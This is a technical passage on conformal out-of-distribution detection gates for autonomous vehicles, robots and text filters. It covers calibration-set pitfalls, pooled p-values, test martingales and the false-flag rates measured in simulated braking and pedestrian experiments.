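αi / (K × C), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

The scores all describe the same input, so the false-flag bound has to hold under any dependence between them, and the sum in C ensures that it does. The designer chooses ε, a positive margin that allows for the randomness of the calibration set.

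With 11 scores, a 10% target and ε = 1, a single score can trigger a flag by itself only if its p-value is at most 0.15%. Splitting the 10% evenly across the scores, with the same margin, would raise this limit to 0.45%. The procedure is more lenient than the even split only when at least four of the 11 p-values are small, so it suits scores that tend to respond together.

The guarantee holds for the calibration set in use with confidence 1 − δ if the set is large enough. For each i, let a be n + 1 times the i-th limit, rounded down. By the Beta law, the share of valid inputs whose p-value for a given score is at or below that limit follows a Beta(a, n + 1 − a) distribution. The set is large enough if, for every i, this share is at most 1 + ε times its mean with probability at least 1 − δ/K².

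For 11 scores, a 10% target, ε = 1 and 90% confidence, the condition requires roughly 10,600 calibration examples. Raising ε to 2 reduces this to about 6,000 but makes every limit stricter by a third.

Magesh and colleagues tested the procedure with two standard image classifiers, ResNet34 and DenseNet. The valid inputs came from either CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, or SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. In all four combinations, the measured false-alarm rate stayed within the theoretical limit. It was well below the limit for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and close to it for ResNet34 on SVHN.

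The 5,000 calibration images came from each data set's training portion. If the networks had been pre-trained on these images, the thresholds would tend to be too low, but the false-alarm rates show no sign of serious harm.

Combining scores also made detection more consistent. In a test with ResNet34, CIFAR-10 as the valid data and a 10% false-alarm rate, the 11 scores together caught 97% to 98% of inputs from each of four OOD data sets. The best single type of score caught 92% to 96%, and the worst caught 73% to 81%. A majority vote among the detectors, set to the same false-alarm rate, caught 81% to 91%. For images, then, a designer can add detectors and still control false flags, but only if the calibration accounts for all of them.

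### Pooling p-values that share a calibration set

Several mildly unusual inputs in a row may be stronger evidence of a problem than one very unusual input. Fisher's method, a standard way to pool such evidence, computes

F = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_m)

from m p-values. If all the inputs are valid and the p-values are independent and uniform, F follows a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. The test raises an alarm when F exceeds that distribution's 95th percentile, for a 5% false-alarm rate.

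Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are not independent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks slightly more unusual than it should, and Fisher's method adds up these small errors. Bates and colleagues proved that the correlation between any two of the p-values is 1/(n + 2). Each correlation is small, but the number of pairs grows with the square of m, so the variance of F is about 1 + m/n times what it would be if the p-values were independent.

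When the test batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the standard deviation of F doubles. The false-alarm rate then rises from the nominal 5% to 20.5% on average over calibration sets, and for one calibration set in ten it is at least 71.7%. These figures are large-sample limits, and they hold even when the test inputs are independent.

Bates and colleagues also give a corrected critical value. If c is the usual chi-square cutoff, the correction replaces it with

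2m + √(1 + m/n) × (c − 2m).

The mean of F for valid inputs is 2m, so the formula increases the distance between the mean and the cutoff to match the wider spread. With 100 calibration scores and 300 test inputs, the cutoff rises from 658 to 716. This restores the 5% rate only on average over calibration sets. By the same large-sample formulas, one set in ten would still give a rate above about 14%.

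The shared calibration set matters much less for a gate that pools its last 20 checks and has 1,000 calibration scores. It would raise the average false-alarm rate only from 5% to about 5.2%. Dependence between the checks is then the larger problem. Suppose a car waits at a light and ten successive frames give the same p-value. Fisher's method at a 5% level raises an alarm whenever that value is below about 0.21, so even a slightly unusual valid scene triggers it. About 21% of such waits would cause a false alarm.

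*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) combines p-values from a single window of 16 consecutive video frames instead of pooling them across successive moments. The detector alters the window's timing at random, for example by reversing the frames, shuffling them or doubling the speed. A network trained on valid windows predicts which change was made, and its error is the nonconformity score. The detector repeats this 20 times on the same window and combines the 20 p-values with Fisher's method.

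Each calibration set contains one window drawn at random from each recorded drive, with a new draw for each of the 20 p-values. The weather experiment had 13 calibration drives, so no single p-value could fall below 1/14, or 7.1%, which is too high for a 5% target. Pooling the p-values avoids this limit, and it also improved detection. On simulated drives that gradually turned foggy, the area under the ROC curve was 99.7%, compared with 86.1% for the best of three earlier detectors.

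The false-flag guarantee is less secure. The proof treats the 20 p-values as independent because the random changes are independent, but the p-values all describe the same window. A valid window that is difficult for the network is likely to produce high errors under many of the changes. Magesh and colleagues similarly note that p-values from different scores are highly dependent when the scores are computed from one input.

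The bound also applies to only one window at a time. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for a sequence would require a fresh calibration set for every window, which is too slow in real time. They instead reuse one fixed set, and say the average false-detection rate over a sequence may then match or exceed the target.

In their test of the false-flag rate, the average rate was in line with the target at all ten levels from 5% to 50%. But the test used five p-values per window and about 862 calibration windows, which included every overlapping window from 34 drives. It provides little evidence about the version with 20 p-values and only 13 or 14 calibration windows.

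### Test martingales over a long run

Every method described so far either fixes the number of checks in advance or bounds the error at only one check. A test martingale bounds the chance of a false alarm over a run of any length. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who bets that the inputs have stopped coming from the usual source.

The gambler starts with a capital of 1. At each new input, the monitor computes a p-value and multiplies the capital by a betting function whose average from 0 to 1 is 1. One simple choice is 1.5 − p, which increases the capital when p is below 0.5. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.45, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the inputs are valid, the p-values are independent and uniform, so the bets are fair and the expected capital stays at 1.

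The chance that the capital ever reaches c is then at most 1/c, however many checks are run. This result is called Ville's inequality. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a threshold of 100, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

The bets are fair only if the p-values are independent. The monitor therefore compares each new input with all the earlier ones, including those that have arrived since monitoring began, and breaks ties at random. If the stream is exchangeable, this makes the p-values independent, whereas comparing every input with the same fixed calibration set would not.

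The tradeoff is a slower response. With the bet above, even the strangest possible input multiplies the capital by only 1.5, so an alarm takes at least 12 inputs from the starting capital. Vovk and colleagues measured the delay using a prediction model trained on white wines and a stream of wines that switched from white to red. At a threshold of 100, the median delay after the switch ranged from 29 to 720 wines, depending on the score. At five checks a second, even the shortest of these delays would last almost six seconds.

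The delay can also grow as the run goes on. While nothing changes, the gambler usually loses money, because typical capital can shrink towards zero even when the bets are fair and the average stays constant. In simulations with a million valid inputs, the median final capital was about 10^−1720. From that level, a martingale would need a very long series of unusual inputs to recover.

Vovk and colleagues therefore add two older procedures, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, which measure how much the capital has grown since earlier points in the run. These instead guarantee that, with a threshold of c, the average time to a false alarm is at least c checks. If the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure restarts after each alarm, false alarms also make up at most 1/c of checks in the long run. A false alarm will eventually occur, and its timing varies widely. With a threshold of one million, the simulated average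 was about 1.1 million checks, but a quarter of the runs had a false alarm within 320,000 checks, or about 18 hours at five checks a second.

A martingale alarm applies to the whole stream and doesn't identify a particular input as OOD. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for these methods, presents martingales mainly as a way to detect changes over time. It leaves the designer to choose the response, such as retraining or recalibration.

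Successive camera frames are not exchangeable, so a long but ordinary tunnel can produce a run of small p-values that makes the capital grow even though the data are valid. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches, but a gate that must decide whether to brake can't wait for a batch. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) studies another difficulty, which arises in systems that keep adapting while they run. The monitored network produces the scores, so they may stop being exchangeable as the network changes.

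Both problems are smaller if the network stays fixed and the monitor uses one score per trip, such as the highest score from that trip. An operator with many vehicles could collect these scores and feed them to the martingale in shuffled batches. The martingale would then test whether current trips still resemble earlier ones, but it would respond too slowly to protect any single trip.

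## Experiments on recorded data: when the calibration set misrepresents valid inputs

The limits on false flags for a single check and for a whole trip both assume that the calibration examples represent the valid inputs the system will receive. False-flag rates measured on recorded data are close to the target when this assumption holds, but can be several times the target when it doesn't. In one extreme case, the gate flags every valid input.

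### Measured rates when the calibration data are representative

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) tested the Beta law by dividing about 530,000 extra images from the SVHN house-number set into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they chose the threshold for a 10% target and measured the false-flag rate on all the other images. The 53 rates scattered around 10%, and a Beta curve fitted to them had nearly the parameters that the theory predicts. For calibration sets of this size, the law gives a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so most of these gates should flag between 9.4% and 10.6% of valid images. The experiment confirms the formula, but only where its assumptions were almost guaranteed to hold, because all the images came from one collection.

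*iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) reported similar agreement with smaller calibration sets. Its network learns to predict how an image has changed after random scaling, rotation and shifting, and the prediction error serves as the score. The detector applies five random changes to each image and adds up the five errors. Because it ranks only this total, rather than pooling p-values as CODiT does, dependence between the errors does not weaken the guarantee.

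In one experiment, 1,000 calibration images were drawn at random from 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 photographs. The draw was repeated five times, with ten target false-flag rates from 5% to 50%. On average, the false-flag rate stayed at or below the target. Larger calibration sets, of up to 4,000 images, gave similar results. But five draws from the same 5,000 images are too few to show how far the rate can be from the target with a single calibration set.

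A gate for robot movements also met a much lower target. In *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared short sequences of movements proposed by a robot's controller with expert demonstrations. With 500 calibration examples and a 0.5% target, the gate flagged 0.3% of unaltered sequences, averaged over three simulated tasks. Rounding lowers the expected rate to 2/501, or 0.4%, and the Beta law gives a standard deviation of almost 0.3 percentage points for one calibration set. The observed rate is therefore about what the theory predicts.

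Two other 2026 papers calibrate gates for language models. These gates filter text rather than control a vehicle or robot, but the papers set the thresholds in the same way, so they test the same statistics.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) used three language models to score how suspicious an email looks. They calibrated each on 2,000 legitimate emails with a 1% target and tested it on 3,911 other legitimate emails from the same collections. The gate flagged 0.6% of these when it used a fine-tuned BERT model, 0.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.1% with GPT-4o. When the threshold came from an ordinary validation set instead, the Claude gate flagged 4.0%.

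The very low false-flag rate for GPT-4o is due to ties. The model gave only ten different scores across the corpus, and a gate has to flag all the emails with a given score or none of them. To keep the false-flag rate under 1%, the gate had to use a threshold that put the rate well below that limit, and it caught only 56% of the phishing and spam. Averaging three randomised runs of GPT-4o produced 105 different scores, and the gate then caught 73% with a false-flag rate of 0.5%.

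In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a gate that rejects requests a specialised chatbot isn't meant to answer. At a 5% target, it flagged between 1.1% and 8.6% of held-out valid text across five data sets. Small samples may explain this wide spread, since only a tenth of the valid data went into calibration and a fifth into testing. With a pool of 1,000 examples, there would be 100 for calibration and 200 for testing. Sampling both sets would give the flag rate a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, so a rate of 8.6% would not be unusual. In a separate test on valid sentences from a larger data set, gates using five scores each flagged 5% or 6%.

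### Calibration examples reused from training

A designer with little data may be tempted to calibrate on the training examples, whose low scores make the threshold too low.

The extreme case is the nearest-neighbour distance, which measures how far a new input lies from the closest stored training example. If the designer calibrates on the stored examples and lets each one count as its own neighbour, every calibration score is zero, and so is the threshold, whatever the target rate. A new valid input is almost never an exact copy of a stored example, so its distance is above zero and the gate flags it. The false-flag rate is 100%, and adding more examples of the same kind does not lower it.

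Most models memorise their training data less completely. If scores on new valid inputs follow a bell curve, and scores on the training examples follow the same curve half a standard deviation lower, a gate calibrated on the training examples with a 5% target flags 12.6% of new valid inputs. With a gap of one standard deviation, it flags 26%.

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Anomaly Detection with Cross-Conformal p-Values*, also warn that scores from training data would most likely be lower than those of new valid inputs, but they don't measure the difference. The size of the effect must depend on the model, since Magesh and colleagues calibrated on training images without obvious harm.

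Leave-one-out calibration avoids reuse without setting any data aside. The designer trains n models, each on all the examples except one, and scores each example with the model that was not trained on it. These n scores form the calibration set, and a final model trained on everything scores the new inputs. A nearest-neighbour distance requires no retraining, because the designer only has to exclude each stored example from its own neighbours. For a large neural network, n rounds of training would take far too much computation. Dividing the data into a few parts and leaving out one part at a time requires fewer rounds.

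Hennhöfer and Preisach compared these methods with an ordinary held-out calibration set on ten public data sets. Their detector was an isolation forest, which scores an example by how few random cuts separate it from the rest. One in ten test examples was an outlier, and the target false discovery rate was 20%. Every method stayed below the target on average, and leaving examples out helped most when data were scarce. On WBC, a small set of breast-cancer records, leave-one-out calibration found 76% of the outliers, compared with 32% for the ordinary method. On the larger Musk data set, leave-one-out calibration found 19% and the ordinary method found 26%.

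These results are for batches of inputs tested together, so they don't give a false-flag rate per check. The counting argument behind the usual guarantee also doesn't apply exactly, because the final model differs slightly from the n models that produced the calibration scores. This matters most for unstable models, whose scores can change considerably when one example is missing. For such models, Hennhöfer and Preisach also tested a version that keeps all n models and gives each new input the median of their scores.

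They also define a bootstrap version but leave it out of their experiments. It draws random samples from the data with replacement, trains a model on each sample and scores the examples that the sample left out. With 100 examples, a sample of the same size leaves out about 37, so 100 samples yield some 3,700 calibration scores. This lowers the smallest possible p-value to about 0.03%, which is below a 0.1% target, but all the scores describe the same 100 examples, which contain very little information about the most unusual 0.1% of valid inputs.

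### Kinds of valid input that the calibration set lacks

Recordings often leave out something that the system is meant to handle. If night scenes make up 30% of a vehicle's traffic but the engineers calibrated only on daytime recordings, the gate might flag 5% of day scenes and 60% of night scenes. Its overall false-flag rate is then

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%.

More daytime recordings would not help, since they would only bring the rate for day scenes closer to 5%.

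Bista and colleagues give a general upper limit of α + d on the false-flag rate, where d is the total variation distance between the calibration source and the valid inputs the system receives. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any one set of inputs. Here d is 30%, because night scenes make up 30% of the traffic and the calibration source never produces them. The limit is therefore 35%, and a gate that flagged every night scene would have a false-flag rate of 33.5%. Engineers rarely know d in practice, so the formula is more useful for understanding a high rate than for predicting one.

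Li and colleagues measured something similar in text. They calibrated gates on customers' messages to a bank, with a 5% target, and then had a language model write 500 paraphrases that kept the customers' intent. In a related test, they used messages with intents that the service did not support. The share flagged varied greatly with the score:

| Score | Paraphrases of supported requests flagged | Unsupported requests flagged |
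|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 13% | 4% |
| Dropout (scoring with random parts of the network switched off) | 14% | 4% |
| Distance to nearest valid examples | 73% | 9% |
| Distance from the main directions of valid data (PCA) | 89% | 12% |
| Distance from the centre, scaled by spread (Mahalanobis) | 100% | 18% |

The three distance scores increase whenever a message's internal representation in the language model moves away from those of the valid examples, and rewording the message is enough to move it. The linear classifier learned to recognise a particular sample of unsuitable text, so it did not flag most reworded messages, but it also accepted nearly all the unsupported requests. Every score flagged paraphrases more often than requests it should have rejected. The columns are only roughly comparable because the gates in the two tests were tuned on different OOD examples, but the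 gap is large for all five scores.

Whether these count as false flags depends on what the service is for. If customers may word a request however they like, the paraphrases are valid inputs of a kind missing from the calibration set. If only messages like the originals are valid, the flags are harmless-novelty flags. In both cases, the gate turns away people the chatbot is supposed to help.

A gap in the calibration set doesn't always cause false flags, as Sun and colleagues found in a small experiment with points in a plane. The points formed eight classes, each filling one square of a checkerboard. They trained a flow model on all eight classes to turn random noise into points of a requested class. To score a point, they ran the model backwards with the class label and measured how far the resulting noise value was from the centre of the noise distribution. A point that fits its label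 should map back to a typical noise value.

They then removed classes from the calibration set until only one of the eight remained, while testing points from a removed class. The gate kept accepting these points. Since the model maps every class to the same noise distribution, scores from the remaining classes were a good substitute for scores from the missing ones. With the tested class still missing from calibration, the gate rejected all the displayed points from three other classes when they came with the wrong label, so it had not simply become lenient.

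The paper plots the effect of removing classes but reports no rates, and its two-dimensional points are far simpler than camera images. The model had also been trained on the missing class, a protection that a network that has never processed a night scene would lack. Still, the experiment shows that the harm depends on whether the missing inputs score differently from those in the calibration set. Engineers with a few dozen night recordings can check for such a difference by comparing night and daytime scores, even if they have too few recordings to set a separate threshold.

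The way engineers confirm that examples are valid can also distort the calibration set. Bista and colleagues point out that confirmed legitimate emails are those the system cleared automatically, an analyst reviewed or a customer vouched for, and that none of these groups is a random sample. They suggest matching the calibration set to the expected inputs on known features, such as the share of emails with full headers.

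A gate flags more valid inputs each time engineers recalibrate it only on inputs it has passed. The first gate flags the 5% of valid inputs with the highest scores. If the engineers discard those inputs and recalibrate on the rest, the new threshold cuts off 5% of what remains, so the gate flags 9.75% of all valid inputs. After ten recalibrations, it flags 43%. To prevent this, someone has to review flagged inputs and return the valid ones to the calibration set.

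### Neighbouring frames that count as separate examples

A camera recording ten frames a second produces 600 almost identical images during a minute in a traffic jam, and a calibration program counts them as 600 examples.

The effect on the threshold is clearest in the extreme case where all the frames of a drive have the same score. With 25 drives of 400 frames each, there are 10,000 scores. For a 5% target, the usual formula gives K = ⌈10,001 × 0.95⌉ = 9,501, so the threshold is the 9,501st smallest score. This is the second-highest of only 25 independent values, one per drive. By the Beta law, the false-flag rate on new drives averages 2/26, or 7.7%, and exceeds 10% for about 27% of such calibration sets. If the 10,000 scores had been independent, the rate would have averaged 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

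A designer who takes one random frame from each drive has 25 calibration scores, and K is 25. The threshold is the highest score, and the average false-flag rate is 1/26, or 3.8%. The smaller calibration set gives the more reliable gate here because its stated size is correct. Contreras and colleagues sampled their pedestrian paths in this way. Frames within a real drive vary, so less information is lost than in this example, but the designer can't tell how much less from the number of frames alone.

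Splitting a recording into training and calibration data frame by frame causes another problem. Almost every calibration frame then has a near-copy in the training data, taken a tenth of a second earlier or later, so its nearest-neighbour distance is close to zero, much as if the designer had reused the training data for calibration. Test frames from the same drives also have near-copies in the training data, so the measured false-flag rate looks correct, and the extra false flags appear only on a new drive. Engineers can avoid this by assigning each whole drive to either training or calibration. Leave-one-out calibration likewise has to leave out a whole drive at a time.

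### Conditions that change after calibration

A calibration set can be accurate when engineers collect it and out of date a year later. Lenses get scratched, seasons change and software updates alter the images. If the scores of ordinary scenes rise while the threshold stays the same, the gate flags more of them. These count as harmless-novelty flags as long as the learned component still works well.

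The relative increase in false flags is larger for stricter targets. In the bell-curve example, a rise in scores of half a standard deviation increases the false-flag rate from 5% to 12.6%, from 1% to 3.4%, or from 0.1% to almost 0.5%, depending on the target. The 12.6% figure is the same as for reused training data because only the gap between calibration scores and new scores matters. A large calibration set does not prevent this, because it only locates the old threshold more precisely.

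Changing the scoring model can have the same effect, even if the world stays the same. Bista and colleagues advise engineers to freeze the updated model, collect new valid examples that were not used to train it, and score them to set a new threshold before deployment. Keeping the old threshold would mean comparing the new model's scores with a value on the old model's scale.

Recalibration after a physical change needs more care, because someone first has to check that the learned component still performs well in the new conditions. If dirt on a lens has raised the scores, the camera's position estimates may also have become worse. A new threshold based on dirty-lens images would then stop the flags without making the system safer. Adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the threshold while the system runs, carries a similar risk.

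An operator can detect a change by monitoring how often the gate flags inputs. Li and colleagues do this with a betting scheme like the test martingales, but it bets on flags instead of p-values. With their default settings and a large calibration set, each flag multiplies the capital by about 6, and each accepted input multiplies it by about 0.74. If the gate's true flag rate stays at or below 5%, the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. On streams of ordinary valid sentences, it reached 100 in 2% of runs or fewer, depending on the score.

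With these settings, the capital tends to grow only if the gate flags more than about 15% of inputs, so a drift that doubles the false-flag rate from 5% to 10% would usually go unnoticed. The paraphrase results are consistent with this calculation. The linear classifier flagged 13% of paraphrases, and its capital reached 100 in only 40% of streams. The three distance scores flagged at least 73%, and their capital reached 100 in every stream. To detect smaller changes, a designer can bet on a flag rate lower than the 30% used here. An alarm can also come from a run of truly OOD inputs or from a calibration set that was unrepresentative by chance from the start.

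### A correct average that hides a rejected minority

A gate can meet its target exactly and still be useless in some conditions. If it flags 1% of the inputs from ordinary conditions, which make up 95% of traffic, and 81% of the inputs from a rarer condition that makes up the other 5%, the overall rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 81% = 5%.

The gate can wrongly flag most valid inputs from a rare condition even when the calibration set contains common and rare conditions in the right proportions and every assumption holds, because the guarantee covers only the average over all valid inputs. Bista and colleagues list subgroup performance among the things their calibration does not guarantee. If the rare condition were snow, for example, a delivery robot with this gate would work well for most of the year and hardly at all in winter, although its annual statistics would look normal.

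Calibrating per group, as in Vovk's spam experiment, gives each group its own threshold. In the snow example, the false-flag rate would fall from 81% to 5% for snow but rise from 1% to 5% for ordinary conditions, because the designer's 5% target now applies to each group. The overall rate would stay at 5%. To keep ordinary conditions at 1%, the designer would have to set a separate target for them, which would lower the overall rate to 1.2%.

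A separate threshold for snow reduces false flags there but also misses more OOD inputs. Suppose valid scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on zero in ordinary conditions and about 3.2 in snow. The original threshold is 2.33, and the snow threshold is 4.85. For OOD inputs in snow whose scores centre on 4, the detection rate falls from 95% to 20%. The original gate caught them only because it flagged almost everything in snow. Reducing both false flags and missed detections would require a score that better separates danger from snowfall.

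Calibrating each group separately also requires more data. Every group needs at least 19 examples for a 5% target, and about 1,000 for the false-flag rate to stay reliably near that target. If snow makes up 5% of the recordings, collecting 1,000 independent snow examples by chance takes about 20,000 recordings. Four kinds of weather, three times of day and five sites make 60 groups, which would need 60,000 examples even if the engineers could collect exactly 1,000 for each group.

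In its audio tests, *iDECODe* held out 15 recordings from each of five kinds of sound. The combined 75 recordings are enough for a 5% target, but a separate gate for one kind of sound would have only 15 and could never flag anything at that target. Using separate gates also requires the system to recognise each input's group correctly during operation. A clock can separate day from night, but if the system misjudges the weather, it will apply the wrong threshold.

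If the groups' scores can be put on a common scale, as in the checkerboard experiment, engineers can use all the examples to set a single threshold for all groups. They still need some examples from each group to confirm that the groups' scores share a scale.

### What recordings cannot show about control

When a gate flags a frame during a replayed drive, the recording doesn't change, so the next frame shows the road as if the car had never braked. A replay is therefore realistic only up to the first flag, and only if the recorded vehicle drove as the tested one would have. That is enough to estimate the chance of at least one false flag per trip, the main statistic for a latching gate, but not how long a stop would last, whether the car behind would hit the braking car, or how often a recoverable gate would flag again.

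The fallback can raise or lower the later false-flag rate. Recordings of normal driving contain few views from a car that has stopped in a moving lane, so these views may score as unusual and keep the gate flagging. But slowing down may also sharpen the camera's images and lower the scores. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for text. They shuffled recorded messages, but real users may change over time or respond to being turned away.

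Recorded labels also rarely establish whether a missed input was dangerous. Sun and colleagues altered robot movements in four ways and measured how many alterations their gate flagged. When the alteration repeated the previous movement sequence, the gate flagged only 34% of cases. During a smooth motion, the repeated sequence may still be suitable, so some of the other 66% may have been harmless. Finding out how many requires having the robot carry out the movements.

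## Driving and control simulations: what false flags cost

Closed-loop simulations, in which the vehicle reacts to each flag, can measure effects of false flags that replayed recordings can't, such as time lost to needless braking or trips the vehicle never finishes. The driving simulations below provide careful counts of the gate's errors, but they have too few runs, or stop too early, to measure the consequences reliably. A simulated robot-arm task with 1,000 starting positions gives clearer figures.

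### Emergency braking in simulated rain

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes an early test of a conformal detector on an emergency braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. One network estimates the distance from camera images, and a learned controller uses this estimate to brake so that the moving car stops 1 to 3 metres short of the other.

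The training images showed at most light rain, with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100, and heavier rain counted as OOD. Rain affects the images but not the road's grip, and it can make the distance estimate badly wrong. In one run the estimate was off by almost 11 metres and the car hit the one in front.

The detector has two versions. The first uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and scores the image by the squared reconstruction error. The second, deep SVDD, uses a network trained to map valid images close to a single point, and scores the image by its squared distance from that point. Both versions use 2,040 calibration images to convert the score into a p-value.

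Flagging every frame with a low p-value would have been unworkable. One braking run in the paper lasts 140 frames, at 20 frames a second. If the frames were independent, a 1% false-flag rate per frame would produce at least one false flag in about three quarters of valid runs of that length. Cai and Koutsoukos instead combine several p-values in a test martingale, which grows when many of them are small. The autoencoder version makes 5, 10 or 20 random reconstructions of each frame and adds up the evidence across frames with the CUSUM procedure. The SVDD version combines the p-values of the last 5, 10 or 20 frames and raises an alarm when the martingale for that window exceeds a threshold.

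Of the 200 simulated runs, 108 stayed within the trained range of rain and 92 went beyond it. Neither version missed any of the 92. The results for the SVDD version show how the window and the threshold affected false alarms and the average delay, measured from the moment the rain setting passed 20:

| Window | Lower alarm threshold | Higher alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 frames | 2 false alarms, 0.76 s delay | 1 false alarm, 1.04 s delay |
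| 10 frames | 1 false alarm, 0.72 s delay | No false alarms, 0.89 s delay |
| 20 frames | 1 false alarm, 0.60 s delay | No false alarms, 0.66 s delay |

For a given window, removing a false alarm made detection slower, but the longest window gave both fewer false alarms and faster detection. The autoencoder version raised zero to two false alarms, with detection delays of 0.88 to 0.99 seconds. Even in 0.66 seconds, the car travels about 18 metres at its initial speed.

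These are good results, but Cai and Koutsoukos chose the alarm thresholds by searching for settings with an average delay under 25 frames, not by setting a target false-alarm rate. If the search used the same 200 runs, the counts are somewhat optimistic. Zero false alarms in 108 runs is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 2.7% of valid runs. The usual martingale bound doesn't apply because frames a twentieth of a second apart are not independent. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge this and rely on the window being short.

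One valid run shows how a false flag can start. About five seconds in, the car passes a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder can't reconstruct accurately, and the p-values fall. They recover once the sign is behind the car. The SVDD version reacts less, which Cai and Koutsoukos attribute to its sliding window.

In their 2022 follow-up, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos weight each part of the image by how much it influences the monitored network's output. An unfamiliar sign then raises the score only slightly if the distance estimate doesn't depend on it.

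Accumulating evidence also takes computing time. The autoencoder needed about 75 milliseconds per frame for 20 reconstructions, but a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds, so that setting could not have kept up on the test computer. Ten reconstructions took 37 milliseconds, and the SVDD version took about 2.

The second experiment in the 2020 paper used a network that steers directly from camera images. An attacker had painted black lines on the road to mislead it. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 attacked runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. The other 36 alarms were correct by the definition of OOD, since no training image showed such lines, but they were not needed to prevent a crash. The paper gives no count of false alarms on unpainted roads for this experiment.

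In the braking experiment, the simulation ended at the first alarm. The counts therefore show how often a fallback would have taken over, as with a latching gate, but not whether the fallback would have prevented the collision or what consequences an unnecessary stop would have had.

### A false flag every five seconds

In the pedestrian simulations of Contreras and colleagues, the car keeps driving after a flag. With a target false-flag rate of 3.96% per check, their gate flagged 12 of 270 valid checks (4.4%) and 91.3% of OOD checks.

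The car makes about 4.8 checks a second, so at the target rate a false flag occurs about every 5.3 seconds on average. Each simulated run lasts 6.3 seconds and contains 27 checks, so a valid run should have about one false flag. The ten runs averaged 1.2.

A single false flag puts the cautious controller in charge until the next check, about 0.2 seconds later, when the car has moved roughly two metres. All 12 false flags add up to about 2.5 seconds in a minute of driving.

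Across the ten attacks, the gate's 20 misses all fell in the first two checks, so it missed both in every run. It then flagged the third, about 0.6 seconds after the attack began. This delay is similar to the shortest ones in the braking experiment, even though the pedestrian gate judges each moment separately.

Contreras and colleagues suggest that a more elaborate detector could respond only to persistent high scores. For example, the car could wait for two flags in a row. If successive checks were independent, this would cut the chance of a false alarm from 4% at any one check to 0.16% at any given pair. The real reduction would be smaller, because a valid walk that looks unusual now will probably still look unusual at the next check. Waiting would also delay the response to an attack by another 0.2 seconds. In that time, a car travelling at 10 metres a second and a pedestrian running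 towards it at 4.5 metres a second would get about three metres closer.

### The simulated test of the Beta law

A rate of 4.4% measured on one calibration set can't show how much the rate varies between sets, so Contreras and colleagues tested this separately. They trained another network to generate artificial walks. In each of 3,000 trials, they drew a new calibration set of 100 points from independent artificial walks, set the threshold at the 97th smallest score, and measured how many points from 150 further walks stayed at or below it. The results closely matched the Beta law.

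Their Theorem 2 reverses the two parameters of the distribution of coverage, the share of valid inputs that pass. It gives the distribution as Beta(n + 1 − K, K), which for n = 100 and K = 97 is Beta(4, 97), with a mean of 4%. An engineer who copied the formula would therefore expect the gate to flag 96% of valid inputs. Coverage actually follows Beta(97, 4), with a mean of 96%, and Beta(4, 97) is the distribution of the false-flag rate. The appendix repeats the reversed order, but the caption to the plotted distribution gives 96%, so the error seems confined to the notation.

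The 3,000 trials confirm the formula, but the program drew every walk independently from the same generator, which guaranteed the formula's assumptions. In the original calibration, each point came from a walk whose other points went into training. Its 14 positions therefore overlap almost entirely with training examples from a moment earlier or later, which may lower its score, whereas the ten test walks were entirely new to the networks. The artificial trials couldn't reveal the effect of this mismatch because their calibration and test walks were all new.

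The measured 4.4% does not suggest serious harm. Networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons may be too small to memorise individual moments of a walk, but a larger network might do so.

### From single checks to pedestrians in traffic

Contreras and colleagues also applied the gate to Trajectron++, a large trajectory predictor, using recorded street scenes from the nuScenes data set. Trajectron++ predicts 25 possible paths for each pedestrian, and the score measures the spread of these paths at the next step. Calibration again used 100 points and K = 97, for a target false-flag rate of about 4% per check. This time, a single flagged moment marked the pedestrian's whole trajectory as OOD.

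The gate flagged 869 of 6,230 valid trajectories (13.9%) and caught 211 of 230 altered ones (91.7%). The altered pedestrians still scored below the threshold at many moments, so judging whole trajectories greatly improved detection but also produced more false flags.

A pedestrian visible for a full 20-second scene has 41 checks. If these were independent and each had a 3.96% chance of a false flag, 81% of valid trajectories would contain at least one false flag. The observed share was 13.9%, which is what fewer than four independent checks would produce. Dependence between successive moments explains at least part of the gap. Many pedestrians were also visible for less than the full scene, so they had fewer checks, and the threshold from this particular calibration set may have given a rate per check below 4%.

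False flags that cluster in this way can last a long time. If every pedestrian had 41 checks and the rate per check were on target, each flagged pedestrian would average about 12 flagged checks. At two checks a second, that is almost six seconds of unnecessary caution, compared with 0.2 seconds for an isolated flag in the crossing simulation.

A car on a busy street also has to respond to everyone in view. If ten pedestrians each had an independent 13.9% chance of a false flag, the gate would falsely flag at least one of them in 78% of scenes. Calibrating on each trajectory's highest score would lower the rate per pedestrian to the target, but the rate per scene would still rise with the number of pedestrians. To control the rate per scene, the designer would have to calibrate on the highest score in the whole scene, which would raise the threshold again and let more dangerous behaviour through.

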